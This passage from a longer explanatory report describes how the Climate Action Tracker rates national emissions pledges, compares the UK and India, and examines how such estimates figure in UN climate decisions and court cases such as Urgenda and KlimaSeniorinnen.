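Until 2021, the tracker rated only a government's target, and only against a fair share. Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort* describes that older approach, which divided each country's fair-share range into three sections.

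Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that a government could earn a good rating for a target it had no policies to meet. The second is that the world had used up so much of its carbon budget that every country needed to start moving toward zero emissions, while many fair-share studies still allowed some poorer countries to emit at high levels.

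Ethiopia is an example of the second problem. Because it has contributed little to past emissions and has limited means, a fair-share standard places no limit on its emissions. In 2021 its policies and its unconditional target both earned the top rating, even though its emissions would keep rising. The new system added a rating of "Highly insufficient" for what Ethiopia would do with foreign support, which lowered its overall rating to "Almost sufficient".

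The revision also made the lower bands stricter. The tracker used to count an emission level as compatible with 2, 3 or 4°C if it gave a 50 per cent chance of staying below that temperature, but raised the required chance to 66 per cent. The required chance for 1.5°C stayed at 50 per cent, although another passage in the same document gives it as two-thirds.

### The domestic pathway

The least-cost standard comes from economic models that find the cheapest way for the world as a whole to meet a temperature limit. The tracker first discards scenarios that depend on implausible amounts of carbon removal. It drops any that remove more than 5 GtCO2 a year in 2050 using power plants that burn biomass and capture the carbon dioxide, or more than 3.6 GtCO2 a year using new forests in the second half of the century.

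The models report emissions for five world regions, so the tracker has to divide each region's total among its countries. Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways* explains how. For energy, industry and waste, it assumes that emissions per dollar of GDP in every country gradually converge on a common regional level by 2100:

Emissions per dollar in year t = 2015 level × (regional level in 2100 ÷ 2015 level)^((t − 2015) ÷ 85)

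Suppose a coal-heavy economy emits 0.8 kg per dollar in 2015, its neighbour emits 0.2 kg, and the regional level in 2100 is 0.1 kg. For 2030, when the target falls due, the formula gives 0.55 kg for the coal-heavy economy and 0.18 kg for its neighbour. If the two economies are the same size, the coal-heavy one is still allotted about three times its neighbour's emissions, compared with four times in 2015. Under the simpler rule for farming, each country keeps its 2015 share of the region's emissions.

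The tracker does this for every scenario, groups the results by temperature and takes the median of each group as the threshold for a band. It switched to scenarios from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report in September 2023. The published description predates that switch, so some details may have changed.

The tracker acknowledges that the models behind these pathways underestimate how early rich countries could reach net zero. The models rely on forests and other land in poorer regions, and they keep fossil fuels in use for longer than more detailed studies find necessary. A developed country should therefore treat its domestic pathway as a minimum.

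### The fair-share range

Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas for a country's fair share. The tracker has collected more than 40 of their studies and sorts the results into seven categories. Some categories base a country's share on its past emissions, some on its wealth or level of development, and some on equal emissions per person. Others combine principles, equalise the costs of cutting emissions, or phase in countries' commitments as they develop.

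The tracker gives each category the same weight, however many studies it contains. It then cuts 5 per cent of the total weight from each end, and the remainder is the country's fair-share range.

The range alone can't settle whether a target is adequate. If every government chose the loosest figure in its own range, each could call its target fair and the world would still miss the temperature goal. So the tracker finds points within the ranges that add up to a given level of warming, and uses the same relative point for every country:

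Country's threshold = strict end of its range + p × (loose end − strict end)

Suppose the world has only two countries. Country D has a fair-share range of 100 to 300 million tonnes in 2030, and Country E's range is 400 to 1,000 million. If holding warming to 2°C requires total emissions of 700 million tonnes, p must be 0.25, which gives thresholds of 150 million for D and 550 million for E. If 3°C corresponds to a total of 900 million, p is 0.5 and the thresholds are 200 million and 700 million. A pledge by D to emit 180 million tonnes falls between its 2°C and 3°C thresholds, so the tracker would rate it "Insufficient".

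When the tracker refers to all countries taking the same approach, it means that each country's emissions sit at the same point along that country's own range. D's pledge is 40 per cent of the way along its range. If E did the same, it would emit 640 million tonnes and the total would be 820 million, which lies between the totals for 2 and 3°C. Countries at the same point can make different percentage cuts and emit different amounts per person. D might have to halve its emissions to reach this point while E's are still growing.

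In a rating against the domestic pathway, the phrase instead refers to the warming that would follow if every country's target lay on a least-cost path for the same temperature. Neither version is a forecast, since no one expects every country to follow the same approach as Britain or India.

### Climate finance

The fair-share standard requires many developed countries to cut emissions by more than they could at home in time. Climate Action Tracker's *Finance* explains that these governments should make up the difference by paying for cuts abroad, while countries whose fair share allows more emissions than their domestic pathway should receive support. The rating therefore starts from the gap between a country's fair share and its domestic pathway, added up from 2017 to 2030. The tracker divides the country's annual climate finance by its average annual gap to get a figure in dollars per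 tonne.

In 2021 the tracker set the lowest threshold at $17 per tonne. This corresponds to the $100 billion a year that developed countries had promised by 2020, assuming half would go to cutting emissions and half to adaptation. The next thresholds were $33 and $67. The tracker counts only public money with climate as its principal purpose and excludes anything that supports fossil fuels.

A country can earn up to 200 of the 275 points for the amount of finance it provides. The other 75 are split equally among whether its finance is growing, what it has promised for the future, and whether it still funds fossil fuels overseas. Suppose a country gets 75 points for the amount, 12.5 for a flat trend, 16.7 for a clear promise to give more, and 25 for having ended its support for fossil fuels abroad. Its total is 129.2 points, or 47 per cent of the maximum, which falls in the "Insufficient"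 range of 40 to 60 per cent.

### Combining the parts

The calculation is easier to follow with the bands numbered from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The tracker starts with the better of the country's fair-share target rating and its finance rating. It averages that with the rating of the domestic or internationally supported target, then averages the result with the policies rating. If the final average falls between two bands, the country gets the worse one.

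The tracker rates a country's policies against whichever standard is more lenient for that country. This is generally the domestic pathway for rich countries and the fair share for poorer ones, which should not have to do more than their fair share without help.

The current methods page mentions only that the tracker "combines" the fair-share and finance ratings. The rule of using the better of the two comes from a flow chart in the 2021 document, but the UK's older results support it. Climate Action Tracker's *United Kingdom* (2022) gave the country a 2 for policies, a 1 for its domestic target, a 3 for its fair-share target and a 4 for finance. Using the better of the last two, the 3, gives an overall score of exactly 2, which matches the published rating of "Almost sufficient". Averaging them would have given 2.125 and a rating of "Insufficient".

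Under this rule, a country's climate finance can raise its overall rating but can't lower it. For example, the British government plans to cut its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income. The tracker strongly criticizes this plan, but the cut can't lower the UK's overall rating.

### The United Kingdom and India

The table shows both countries' ratings for 2030. The UK's ratings are as of August 2026 and come from Climate Action Tracker's *United Kingdom* and its accompanying pages. India's come from the tracker's *India* and its companion page on policies, *India* (2026).

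| Component | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | 316–351 million tonnes: Insufficient, against the domestic pathway | 4.5–4.6 GtCO2e: Insufficient, against the fair share |
| Target against the domestic pathway | 254 million tonnes: Almost sufficient | 4.7–4.8 GtCO2e, conditional: Highly insufficient |
| Target against the fair share | 254 million tonnes: Insufficient | 4.8 GtCO2e, unconditional: Insufficient |
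| Climate finance | Highly insufficient | Not applicable |
| Net-zero target (not counted) | 2050: Acceptable | 2070: Poor |
| Overall | Insufficient | Highly insufficient |

The UK has pledged to cut its emissions to 68 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. Climate Action Tracker's *United Kingdom* (2025) puts the threshold for the top band at 241 million tonnes, a cut of about 70 per cent, so the UK's target is 13 million tonnes too high to qualify.

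British policies are further off. The tracker takes its figures from the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, which judges how likely each policy is to work. If only the credible policies work, the UK will emit 351 million tonnes in 2030. If the policies with some risks also work, it will emit 316 million. The tracker rates the middle of this range, about 334 million. It notes that the low end would have earned "Almost sufficient", so the boundary between that rating and the one below it must lie between 316 and 334 million tonnes.

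The UK rates much worse against its fair share. To improve that rating, it would need to cut emissions by at least 296 million tonnes more than its target requires, according to the tracker, which would bring its 2030 emissions to about minus 42 million tonnes. The equivalent emissions level for 2035 is minus 228 million tonnes. No government could make these cuts at home in the time left, so most of the difference would have to come from climate finance for other countries. The UK promised £11.6 billion for 2021–2026, but it plans to reach that sum partly by relabelling existing aid.

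The better of the UK's fair-share and finance ratings is 3 on the numbered scale. Averaging that with 2 for the domestic target gives 2.5, and averaging the result with 3 for policies gives 2.75, which is rated "Insufficient". Improving the policies rating by one band would bring the score to 2.25, which is still "Insufficient". To get a better overall rating, the UK would have to improve both its policies and its domestic target by one band, or its policies by two.

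India's two standards are the other way round, with the domestic pathway far tighter than the fair share. Its fair share for 2030 is close to its 2023 emissions of 3.9 GtCO2e. Climate Action Tracker's *India already on track to meet new 2035 target* puts the domestic pathway at 54 per cent above 2005 levels, which works out at about 2.9 GtCO2e. The tracker expects other countries to help pay for the extra cuts of roughly 1 GtCO2e.

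India's unconditional pledge is to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 45 per cent from 2005 to 2030. Its conditional pledge is to make half of its power capacity non-fossil by 2030, which it had achieved by July 2025. Capacity is also a weak guide to emissions. Renewables, including large dams, make up about half of India's capacity but only 26 per cent of its generation, and coal generates most of the rest.

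Both targets would allow higher emissions than current policies are likely to produce, so neither requires India to do more than it is already doing. Even so, the unconditional target's rating rose one band from "Highly insufficient" when India strengthened the target in 2022, lowering the emissions it allows from 5.7–5.8 GtCO2e to 4.8 GtCO2e.

India's fair-share rating of 3 and domestic rating of 4 average 3.5. Averaging that with its policies rating of 3 gives 3.25, which the tracker rounds up to 4, "Highly insufficient". Ordinary rounding would have given 3, "Insufficient". The tracker always takes the worse band because it says governments need to act on every front. This is reasonable, but it makes India's overall rating worse than two of its three components.

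The separate ratings are more informative than the overall one. The British and Indian targets both rate "Insufficient" against a fair share, although Britain's requires a steep cut and India's allows emissions to double from 2010 levels. Their policies also share a rating, but the tracker judges them by different standards, so the shared rating doesn't mean the two governments are doing equally well.

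These ratings still use the 2030 targets. The tracker separately checks whether each newer 2035 target is compatible with 1.5°C. The UK's 2035 target allows emissions of 153 million tonnes, below the domestic threshold of 169 million. It was the first from a developed country to pass that test, but it does not meet the tracker's fair-share standard.

India's 2035 targets fail both standards in Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026). The unconditional target corresponds to 6.3 GtCO2e, above the fair-share threshold of 3.5 GtCO2e. The conditional target corresponds to 5.2–5.8 GtCO2e, roughly two and a half times the domestic threshold of 2.2 GtCO2e.

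The 6.3 figure can be roughly reproduced from India's pledge and growth forecasts. The promised cut in emissions per unit of GDP rises only from 45 per cent in 2030 to 47 per cent in 2035, which lowers the permitted ratio by less than 4 per cent. Forecasts cited by Carbon Brief put economic growth at 6.1 per cent a year, or about 34 per cent over those five years. Permitted emissions therefore rise by about 30 per cent, from 4.8 to 6.2 GtCO2e. The tracker expects current policies alone to cut the ratio by 54–60 per cent by 2035, more than the pledge requires.

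### Whether the 2026 pathways changed the scale

The tracker has kept the same rating scale since it adopted its "Paris-aligned" global pathways in November 2026. Its methods page still lists the same five bands, and India's page showed the same ratings after the switch.

But the rating scale is now inconsistent with the tracker's global pathways. The published definition of a 1.5°C-compatible pathway requires warming to stay below 1.6°C throughout the century, while the tracker's new pathways peak at around 1.7°C. Unless the tracker redefines its top band, it will be rating countries against a standard it no longer applies to the world as a whole.

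A new definition could move countries between bands without any change in what they do. This has already happened to the UK, whose 2030 target was in the top band in 2022 and then, though unchanged, dropped to "Almost sufficient" when the tracker adopted newer scenarios. Because the world had delayed cutting emissions, the newer scenarios required faster cuts from every country, including those that had been making cuts.

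The next revision could reverse both results. Climate Analytics' *What is United Kingdom's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?* uses a newer scenario called Highest Possible Ambition, in which British emissions fall by 66 per cent by 2030 and 82 per cent by 2035. If the tracker used that pathway for its ratings, the UK's 68 per cent target for 2030 would pass and its 81 per cent target for 2035 would narrowly fail.

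### Disputes over the two standards

Critics of least-cost pathways argue that they build in present inequality. Under a model that minimizes the world's total costs, India might close a coal plant before Britain insulates a house, because closing the plant costs less per tonne of emissions avoided. The calculation leaves out which country grew rich on past emissions. Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, notes that the IPCC itself acknowledges that most of these scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity.

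The tracker's domestic 1.5°C thresholds for 2035 are 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2e for India and 169 million for the UK. India will have roughly 1.6 billion people by then and the UK about 72 million, so the thresholds come to about 1.4 tonnes per person in India and 2.3 in the UK. The UK has emitted far more per person than India for two centuries, and it would still be emitting about 70 per cent more per person on a path that the tracker calls compatible with 1.5°C.

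Climate Analytics replies that least-cost pathways show where and when the world can cut emissions cheaply, not who should pay. On that reading, richer countries should fund part of the cuts India needs to meet its tight threshold. This is a good defence of the thresholds, but it depends on richer countries providing the money, and the tracker rates Britain's climate finance "Highly insufficient".

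It is a weaker defence of the overall rating. India is rated "Insufficient" on everything it is supposed to do with its own resources, and only its conditional target lowers its overall rating to "Highly insufficient". The tracker would say that India controls what it asks for. If India filed a conditional target one band stronger and listed the support it needs, its overall rating would rise to "Insufficient", but it would not have to do anything more unless the support came. The overall rating therefore depends partly on how a government words its request for support.

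Critics also object that the fair-share range hides a moral choice by averaging many studies. Kartha and colleagues argued in 2018 that some methods presented as equitable are biased against poorer countries, and that combining them with other methods carries the bias into the result. Their main example was grandfathering, which allocates future emissions to countries in proportion to their current emissions. IGSD, a US environmental policy institute, noted in 2023 that the IPCC has recorded this criticism, including the view that grandfathering is morally "perverse". Dooley and colleagues added in 2021 that no way of calculating fair shares is neutral, so analysts should defend their ethical choices openly.

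One of the tracker's seven categories includes studies in which emissions per person gradually converge from present levels, so high emitters keep part of their advantage for years, though no category is plain grandfathering. The tracker also chose to weight the categories equally. Ability to pay appears in three of the seven, and sorting the studies differently would give it more or less influence. The tracker then cuts 5 per cent from each end of the range. Each cut equals about a third of one category's weight, which could matter a lot if a single principle supplies most of the strictest figures. The range also depends on which studies researchers have written, and Niklas Höhne, who helped develop the rating method, co-wrote several of them.

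The tracker decides more than it suggests when it describes its approach as building a range "instead of deciding what is fair". *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* finds that the literature as a whole gives large ranges of fair targets, so almost any government can find a formula that makes its own target look fair. The tracker's approach has the advantage of stopping governments from each choosing their own formula, because it holds every country to the same relative point on its range. The tracker also publishes the ranges for the separate categories, so a reader who rejects one principle can look at the others. Even so, it is hard to name a moral theory under which the same point on two different ranges represents the same effort.

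For many large economies, the choice of method affects how far a pledge falls short more than whether it falls short. Oxfam (2023) compared the G20 countries' pledges with three calculations of their fair shares for 1.5°C, and almost every member fell short on all three. The exact fair share matters more in court, where a judge may need a figure that a government is obliged to meet.

Robiou du Pont and colleagues have raised a further problem with the year from which analysts divide the remaining emissions. Suppose two countries with equal populations have a joint budget of 1,000 million tonnes from 2015, or 500 million each. Over the next ten years, one emits 400 million and the other 200 million. If analysts keep the 2015 division, the higher emitter has 100 million tonnes left and the lower emitter has 300 million. If they divide the remaining 400 million equally in 2025, each gets 200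 million. The higher emitter then gains 100 million tonnes by having delayed its cuts, and the lower emitter loses the same amount.

The tracker partly guards against this. Several of its categories count past emissions, and its fair-share pathways keep a 2017 start date instead of moving it forward with each update. The UK's negative figures show that past emissions can still count against a country. The domestic pathways are more vulnerable because newer scenarios start from more recent emissions. A country that emitted more than it should have in the meantime then gets a higher starting point, even if the world as a whole has to cut faster.

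### UNEP's narrower test

UNEP avoids most of these disputes by assessing whether each G20 member is on course to meet its own target, without grading whether that target is adequate. Its Emissions Gap Report compares the target with projections of the country's emissions under current policies. This comparison requires no theory of fairness and no national share of a global pathway, which makes it easier for a UN body to publish.

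Judging countries against their own targets can also reverse the order given by their overall ratings. On the tracker's figures, India is on course for its 2030 targets, because its policies lead to emissions of 4.5–4.6 GtCO2e, below the 4.8 GtCO2e its unconditional target allows. The UK, which the tracker rates higher overall, is set to miss its target by 62 to 97 million tonnes.

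## What authority the trackers gained

Trackers cannot bind governments, but governments have repeatedly included the trackers' estimates in decisions under the Paris Agreement. These decisions require consensus, so one determined government can keep an estimate out. The pledge estimates that have been included cover the world as a whole. Ratings of individual countries have been used by campaigners as evidence in court, with much less success.

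### The estimates in UN decisions

In December 2015, in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement (1/CP.21), the parties noted "with concern" that the first pledges would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030. Holding warming below 2°C would require reducing emissions to 40 billion tonnes, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016). The parties thus acknowledged an emissions gap of 15 billion tonnes, although the decision did not state that figure. They gave no emissions figure for 1.5°C and invited the IPCC to help supply one.

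The numbers probably came from the UN climate secretariat, because one paragraph earlier the parties took note of its synthesis report on the pledges. They match that report only loosely, which may be because negotiators rounded. The secretariat's central estimate for 2030 was 56.7 GtCO2e, while UNEP's report that year estimated 56 under the unconditional pledges and 54 with the conditional ones included.

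Eight years later, in Dubai, the parties included projected warming in the outcome of the first global stocktake. They acknowledged "significant collective progress", with expected warming down from 4°C before the Paris Agreement to 2.1–2.8°C if governments fully carried out their latest pledges. UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023) gives no source for that range, but it matches the one in the secretariat's synthesis report from the month before. A few paragraphs later, the text cites that report by name for its estimate that the pledges would cut emissions by 2 per cent on average between 2019 and 2030, or by 5.3 per cent if all conditions were met.

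At COP30, the November 2025 conference in Belém, the parties changed the range to 2.3–2.5°C and added that this was "not sufficient to achieve the temperature goal", according to the UNFCCC record of decision 1/CMA.7. UNEP had published the same range earlier that month. The secretariat had no temperature estimate that year, and the Climate Action Tracker's comparable figure was 2.6°C, so UNEP is almost certainly the source. The parties didn't name UNEP, but they did cite reports by the secretariat elsewhere in the decision, when they acknowledged remaining "challenges, gaps and barriers".

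The parties also left out UNEP's caveats about its change of method and the coming American withdrawal. They came closest to mentioning the withdrawal when they expressed hope that the agreement would "once again enjoy near universality".

The draft cover decision for COP31, the 2026 conference in Antalya, gave a figure of "around 2.6°C". The UNFCCC text of 19 November again names no source. UNEP and the Climate Action Tracker both published 2.6°C that autumn, so the number alone doesn't show which one it came from. UNEP is the more likely source because it and the secretariat had presented their new reports together at the conference two days before the draft appeared, at an event listed in UNFCCC's *Insights from the latest UNEP Emissions Gap Report*.

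| Text | Estimate for the pledges | Verb the parties used | Likely source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2015 (1/CP.21) | 55 billion tonnes in 2030, against 40 for 2°C | "Notes with concern" | Secretariat | Adopted |
| Dubai, 2023 (1/CMA.5) | 2.1–2.8°C | "Acknowledges" | Secretariat | Adopted |
| Belém, 2025 (1/CMA.7) | 2.3–2.5°C | "Acknowledges" | UNEP | Adopted |
| Antalya, draft of 19 November 2026 | Around 2.6°C | "Acknowledges" | UNEP | Never adopted |

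The Climate Action Tracker is probably not the direct source of any of these figures. The parties commissioned the secretariat's report, and they and other governments oversee UNEP, a UN body. But nobody in the negotiations has any formal connection to the tracker, which is run by two research organisations. Its influence is indirect, through the data UNEP takes from it.

The table's temperatures can't be read as a trend, because the secretariat's Dubai range is for the best estimate of peak warming, which is close to a median, while UNEP's figures are levels that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below. Dividing UNEP's figures by 1.1 gives medians of about 2.1–2.3°C for Belém and 2.4°C for Antalya. These medians can be compared with each other, but the Dubai range is so wide that it includes both.

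The Antalya draft's claim of progress compares two figures that rest on different assumptions. The first, "more than 4°C", is the warming that "some projections" expected before the Paris Agreement, presumably with little further climate policy. The second, 2.6°C, assumes that every government keeps its promises. The drop between them is at least 1.4°C. Comparing like with like gives a smaller drop of 0.9°C, as the Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under the policies in place fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.7°C in 2026.

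That draft was also more flattering than the Belém decision because, although the estimate had gone up, the drafters had dropped the admission that the pledges were insufficient from the paragraph. Further down, they expressed "deep concern" that peak warming would exceed 1.5°C, which is weaker because it doesn't identify the pledges as the problem.

### What the wording commits governments to

When the parties "note" or "acknowledge" something, they record it as a fact without requiring anyone to act. "Requests" is stronger, but when the parties requested in the Dubai decision that governments revisit and strengthen their 2030 targets, they added "as necessary" and "taking into account different national circumstances", so a government could reply that its circumstances required no change. They merely encouraged one another to align their next pledges with 1.5°C.

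Conference decisions don't normally create treaty obligations, but a government that joined the consensus in Belém has acknowledged the shortfall and can't easily tell a judge later that it believed the world's pledges were enough.

Judges also use these decisions as evidence of how the parties understand the treaty. The Paris Agreement puts "well below 2°C" first and 1.5°C second, but in its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treated 1.5°C as the primary goal. It relied on later conference decisions that did not amend the treaty, including the one from Dubai, in which the parties resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C.

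The decisions take their benchmarks for 1.5°C from the IPCC. The parties quote its emissions cuts of 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, and in Belém they described the best available science as that "provided by" the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they have already agreed to its figures before they negotiate a decision. UNEP and the secretariat supply the estimates of the pledges' effect that are compared with these benchmarks.

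### The collapse at Antalya

The Antalya draft never gained even this limited status. The conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without adopting its cover decision, which the Turkish and Australian presidency had named the "Antalya Pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft in the final hours. The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance.

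*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) gives a different account, which puts most of the blame on the EU. It says the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to a transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weaknesses on finance. The account appeared in a bulletin from the advocacy group Third World Network, and much of it relies on unnamed sources. But both accounts agree that the fight was about fossil fuels and money, and the estimate of 2.6°C seems to have been uncontroversial.

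Governments did accept other bad news in the pact. The final version recognised that warming would pass 1.5°C in the coming years and that the remaining carbon budget was shrinking fast (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). Governments seem to agree more easily on how serious the problem is than on which fuels to stop burning.

Because the pact was not adopted, the warming estimate of 2.3–2.5°C from Belém is still the latest in an adopted cover decision. UNEP has since replaced it with a higher estimate.

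### No agreement on what a pledge must contain

In Antalya, the parties also failed to decide whether to issue further guidance on the "features" of pledges, meaning the characteristics that every pledge should have. The decision, which bears directly on the trackers' work, had been due there after the parties put the subject off in 2024.

The EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand wanted features that would make future pledges quantifiable and comparable, as did the groups representing small island states and the least developed countries. China, India, Egypt, the African Group and the Arab Group resisted new prescriptions and stressed that each country determines its own pledge, according to Chatterjee's *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (2026). Common features would have spared analysts many of the assumptions they now make about growth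 forecasts, conditions and land use.

China, speaking for a bloc called the Like-Minded Developing Countries, objected that pledges are not meant to be aggregated and that comparing them would be "intrusive". The objection to aggregation is hard to reconcile with the parties' decisions to take note of an aggregate estimate in Paris in 2015 and to ask the secretariat in 2021 to update its synthesis report every year. The objection to comparison is more consistent with the parties' rules for their own reviewers, who may not judge whether a pledge is adequate.

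Egypt's delegate made a better argument by pointing out that nobody has defined a pledge aligned with 1.5°C. To define one, the parties would first have to work out each country's fair share from its historical responsibility. The Dubai decision encourages 1.5°C-aligned pledges without explaining what that means for any one country. The Climate Action Tracker's two standards offer a definition, but governments have adopted neither.

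Egypt also warned that a pledge could have the most elaborate features imaginable and "still have no ambition". That is true, but it is a weak reason to oppose such features, because an unambitious target is easier to spot when all countries state their targets in the same form.

After four rounds of informal talks, the two officials running them proposed continuing the following year. Several developing countries refused because they wanted to close the subject for good, while developed countries wanted to resume in June 2027. Because the countries did not agree, a procedural rule automatically puts the item on the next session's agenda. For now, analysts must keep interpreting whatever governments choose to write.

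These objections apply equally to a rating. A government that considers any official comparison of pledges intrusive is unlikely to accept one from a private project that also grades it. It can reject the whole exercise on grounds of sovereignty without disputing the thresholds or convergence formulas.

### Evidence and findings in the courts

Courts can rule on a single country, which the treaty's own bodies cannot do. But in the main climate cases, the judges took the decisive numbers from sources other than the trackers.

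Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, brought the earliest of these cases, suing its government for cutting emissions too slowly. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order for the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court left the choice of measures to the government, as International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* explains.

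UNEP's reports were part of the record. *Advisory opinion on Cassation* (Langemeijer and Wissink, 2019), in which two legal officers of the court set out the case for the judges, discusses them alongside the IPCC's reports in its opening chapter on the facts and the course of the proceedings. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, so its contents are not findings of the Supreme Court. UNEP's 2013 edition put the gap in 2020 at 8–12 GtCO2e, which helped to show that the world's pledges were too weak and that delay was harmful.

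But a global gap of 8–12 GtCO2e does not show how much the Netherlands should cut. The 25 per cent figure came from the IPCC, which had found in 2007 that developed countries as a group needed to cut emissions by 25–40 per cent by 2020 in scenarios consistent with about 2°C. Governments had repeated this range at successive climate conferences, and the court took this as evidence of broad agreement. The Dutch government objected that the range applied to the group, not to each member. The court answered that each country is responsible for its own part, and that the government had not shown why the Netherlands should do less than the group's minimum.

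The Climate Action Tracker takes the same step from a group to one country with its fair-share ranges. The court's step was simpler because it needed only a minimum share, and a rich country with high emissions per person had little hope of arguing for less than the group's minimum. The approach would be much less convincing for a middle-income country. It also relied on numbers that governments had endorsed, and no government has endorsed a tracker's rating.

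KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, brought the second case. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the association's right to respect for private and family life by failing to protect people adequately from climate change. The judges cited gaps in Swiss law, the country's failure to meet its earlier target, and above all the lack of any quantified national limit on emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise.

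The Swiss government had argued that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget and that its pledge under the Paris Agreement did the job. The judges were not persuaded. Their judgment includes an estimate that starts from the IPCC's global budget of 400 GtCO2 from 2020, for a 67 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Switzerland has about 0.11 per cent of the world's people:

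Swiss carbon budget = 400 GtCO2 × 0.0011 = 0.44 GtCO2

Equal emissions per person would give Switzerland a budget of 0.44 GtCO2. Under the emission cuts then planned, it would use this up by around 2034, before its net-zero date of 2050. Equal emissions per person is a lenient standard for a rich country because it ignores past emissions and ability to pay. The judges noted that Swiss plans exceeded even this budget, but they did not order Switzerland to adopt it or any other. They found a violation because Switzerland had not set any limit. A court can establish this by reading the country's laws, without deciding what rating the country deserves.

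Climate Action Tracker ratings played a larger part in the third case, *Duarte Agostinho*, which the same court decided on the same day. Six young people from Portugal had brought complaints against their own country and more than thirty others, using the ratings as evidence that these governments were doing too little. They also argued that if nobody can agree on a country's fair share, the country shouldn't benefit from the uncertainty by choosing the measure that requires the least of it.

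The judges did not rule on that argument, because they held that the applicants fell outside the jurisdiction of every country except Portugal and should have gone to the Portuguese courts first. The ratings were one side's evidence, and the court neither accepted nor rejected them, so campaigners are wrong to cite the case as either a defeat for the ratings or an endorsement of them.

### The limits of a government's discretion

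The ICJ's opinion of July 2025 came closest to the question that the treaty leaves open. The judges found that countries have limited discretion over the content of their pledges, rejecting several governments' argument that the content is entirely up to each country. Besides filing its pledge on time, each party must do its utmost to make the pledge reflect its highest possible ambition, and together the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The extent of a country's legal obligations depends on its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances.

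A tracker can test whether the pledges, taken together, meet the opinion's requirement. Pledges that lead to about 2.6°C of warming are not capable of limiting it to 1.5°C. The opinion therefore gives the trackers' global estimates a legal relevance they lacked when the parties only "acknowledged" them.

However, a combined shortfall in the pledges does not show which governments are at fault. Take Countries D and E from the earlier example, whose emissions must total no more than 700 million tonnes for 2°C. D pledges to emit no more than 180 million and E no more than 640 million, which together exceed the limit by 120 million. If the fair division is 150 million for D and 550 million for E, both have pledged too little. If it is 190 million for D and 510 million for E, D has done enough and E is responsible for the whole excess. Both divisions lie within the two countries' fair-share ranges.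 The judges listed the factors relevant to such a division but gave no formula for weighing them, and they did not assess any country's pledge.

An advisory opinion isn't binding either, although national courts tend to take the ICJ's reading of a treaty seriously. The opinion has had little effect on the negotiations so far. When some delegates in Antalya wanted the guidance on pledges to mention it, China replied that the opinion went far beyond the Paris Agreement. Egypt argued that it created no need for new features, and that nobody could use it to turn a bottom-up process into a top-down one.

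### The American request to UNEP

The United States asked UNEP to remove American data from the 2025 Emissions Gap Report. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, refused because there is "one planet, one atmosphere", so American emissions count whether or not the country belongs to the treaty. Inside Climate News reported that the United States got only a footnote saying it does not support the report.

UNEP had good reason to refuse. Leaving out American emissions would have lowered the 2024 world total by nearly 6 GtCO2e, about the size of the whole gap that UNEP now reports for 2°C in 2035. Other large emitters could then have asked to be left out too.

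UNEP could refuse because governments comment on the Emissions Gap Report but do not approve it. By contrast, UNEP's flagship environmental outlook has come with a summary for policymakers since 1997, and governments negotiate that summary line by line. In late October 2025, they met for five days and failed to agree on one. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*. Andersen called the outcome regrettable and said the integrity of the report itself was not in question.

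The same government that could obtain only a footnote in one UNEP report helped block the summary of another. The drawback of UNEP's freedom is that no government has formally accepted the contents of the Emissions Gap Report. The IPCC's summaries have that acceptance, which is one reason judges and negotiators rely on them so heavily.

A government can hinder the trackers more effectively by no longer publishing good data than by asking for deletions. Analysts could still estimate its carbon dioxide emissions from fuel statistics, but they would find it much harder to estimate emissions of industrial gases or emissions from farming and forests.

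### Facts and verdicts

The trackers have become accepted sources of fact about the world's pledges. Governments use their estimates without attribution, and nobody in Antalya seems to have offered a rival number. But this acceptance does not give the trackers authority to rule on a country, as the British ratings show.

A judge could treat the UK's 2030 target and the projected shortfall of at least 62 million tonnes as facts. The government set the target, its own adviser supplied the projections, and either side could call an expert to challenge the projections. If the law requires the government to meet its target, the shortfall is strong evidence that the government needs to do more.

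The rating of "Insufficient" is harder for a court to use, because it also depends on the tracker's own choices about fairness and least-cost pathways. It can change even when the country changes nothing, as the rating of the UK's 2030 target did when the tracker adopted newer scenarios. A court could hardly find that such an update had made a lawful target unlawful.

Courts can still use the ratings to shift the burden of argument. If a pledge falls short on every reasonable method, as most G20 pledges did in Oxfam's three calculations for 1.5°C, the government should have to explain which principle of fairness it thinks justifies the pledge. The applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* asked for something close to this. A judge could then use the spread of results as evidence without having to pick one fair share as correct.

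Giving the ratings formal force would be risky because governments that faced legal consequences from a rating would demand a say in the method. Under consensus rules, any of them could then delay it, as governments did with the summary of UNEP's outlook.

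## Whether tracking changes what governments pledge and do

A government can accept a tracker's estimate at a conference and still approve a coal mine at home. Tracking could lead to stronger pledges, stronger policies or lower emissions, and each can happen without the others. The UK, for example, has a fairly strong target for 2030 but is not on course to meet it.

### The fall from 3.6 to 2.6°C

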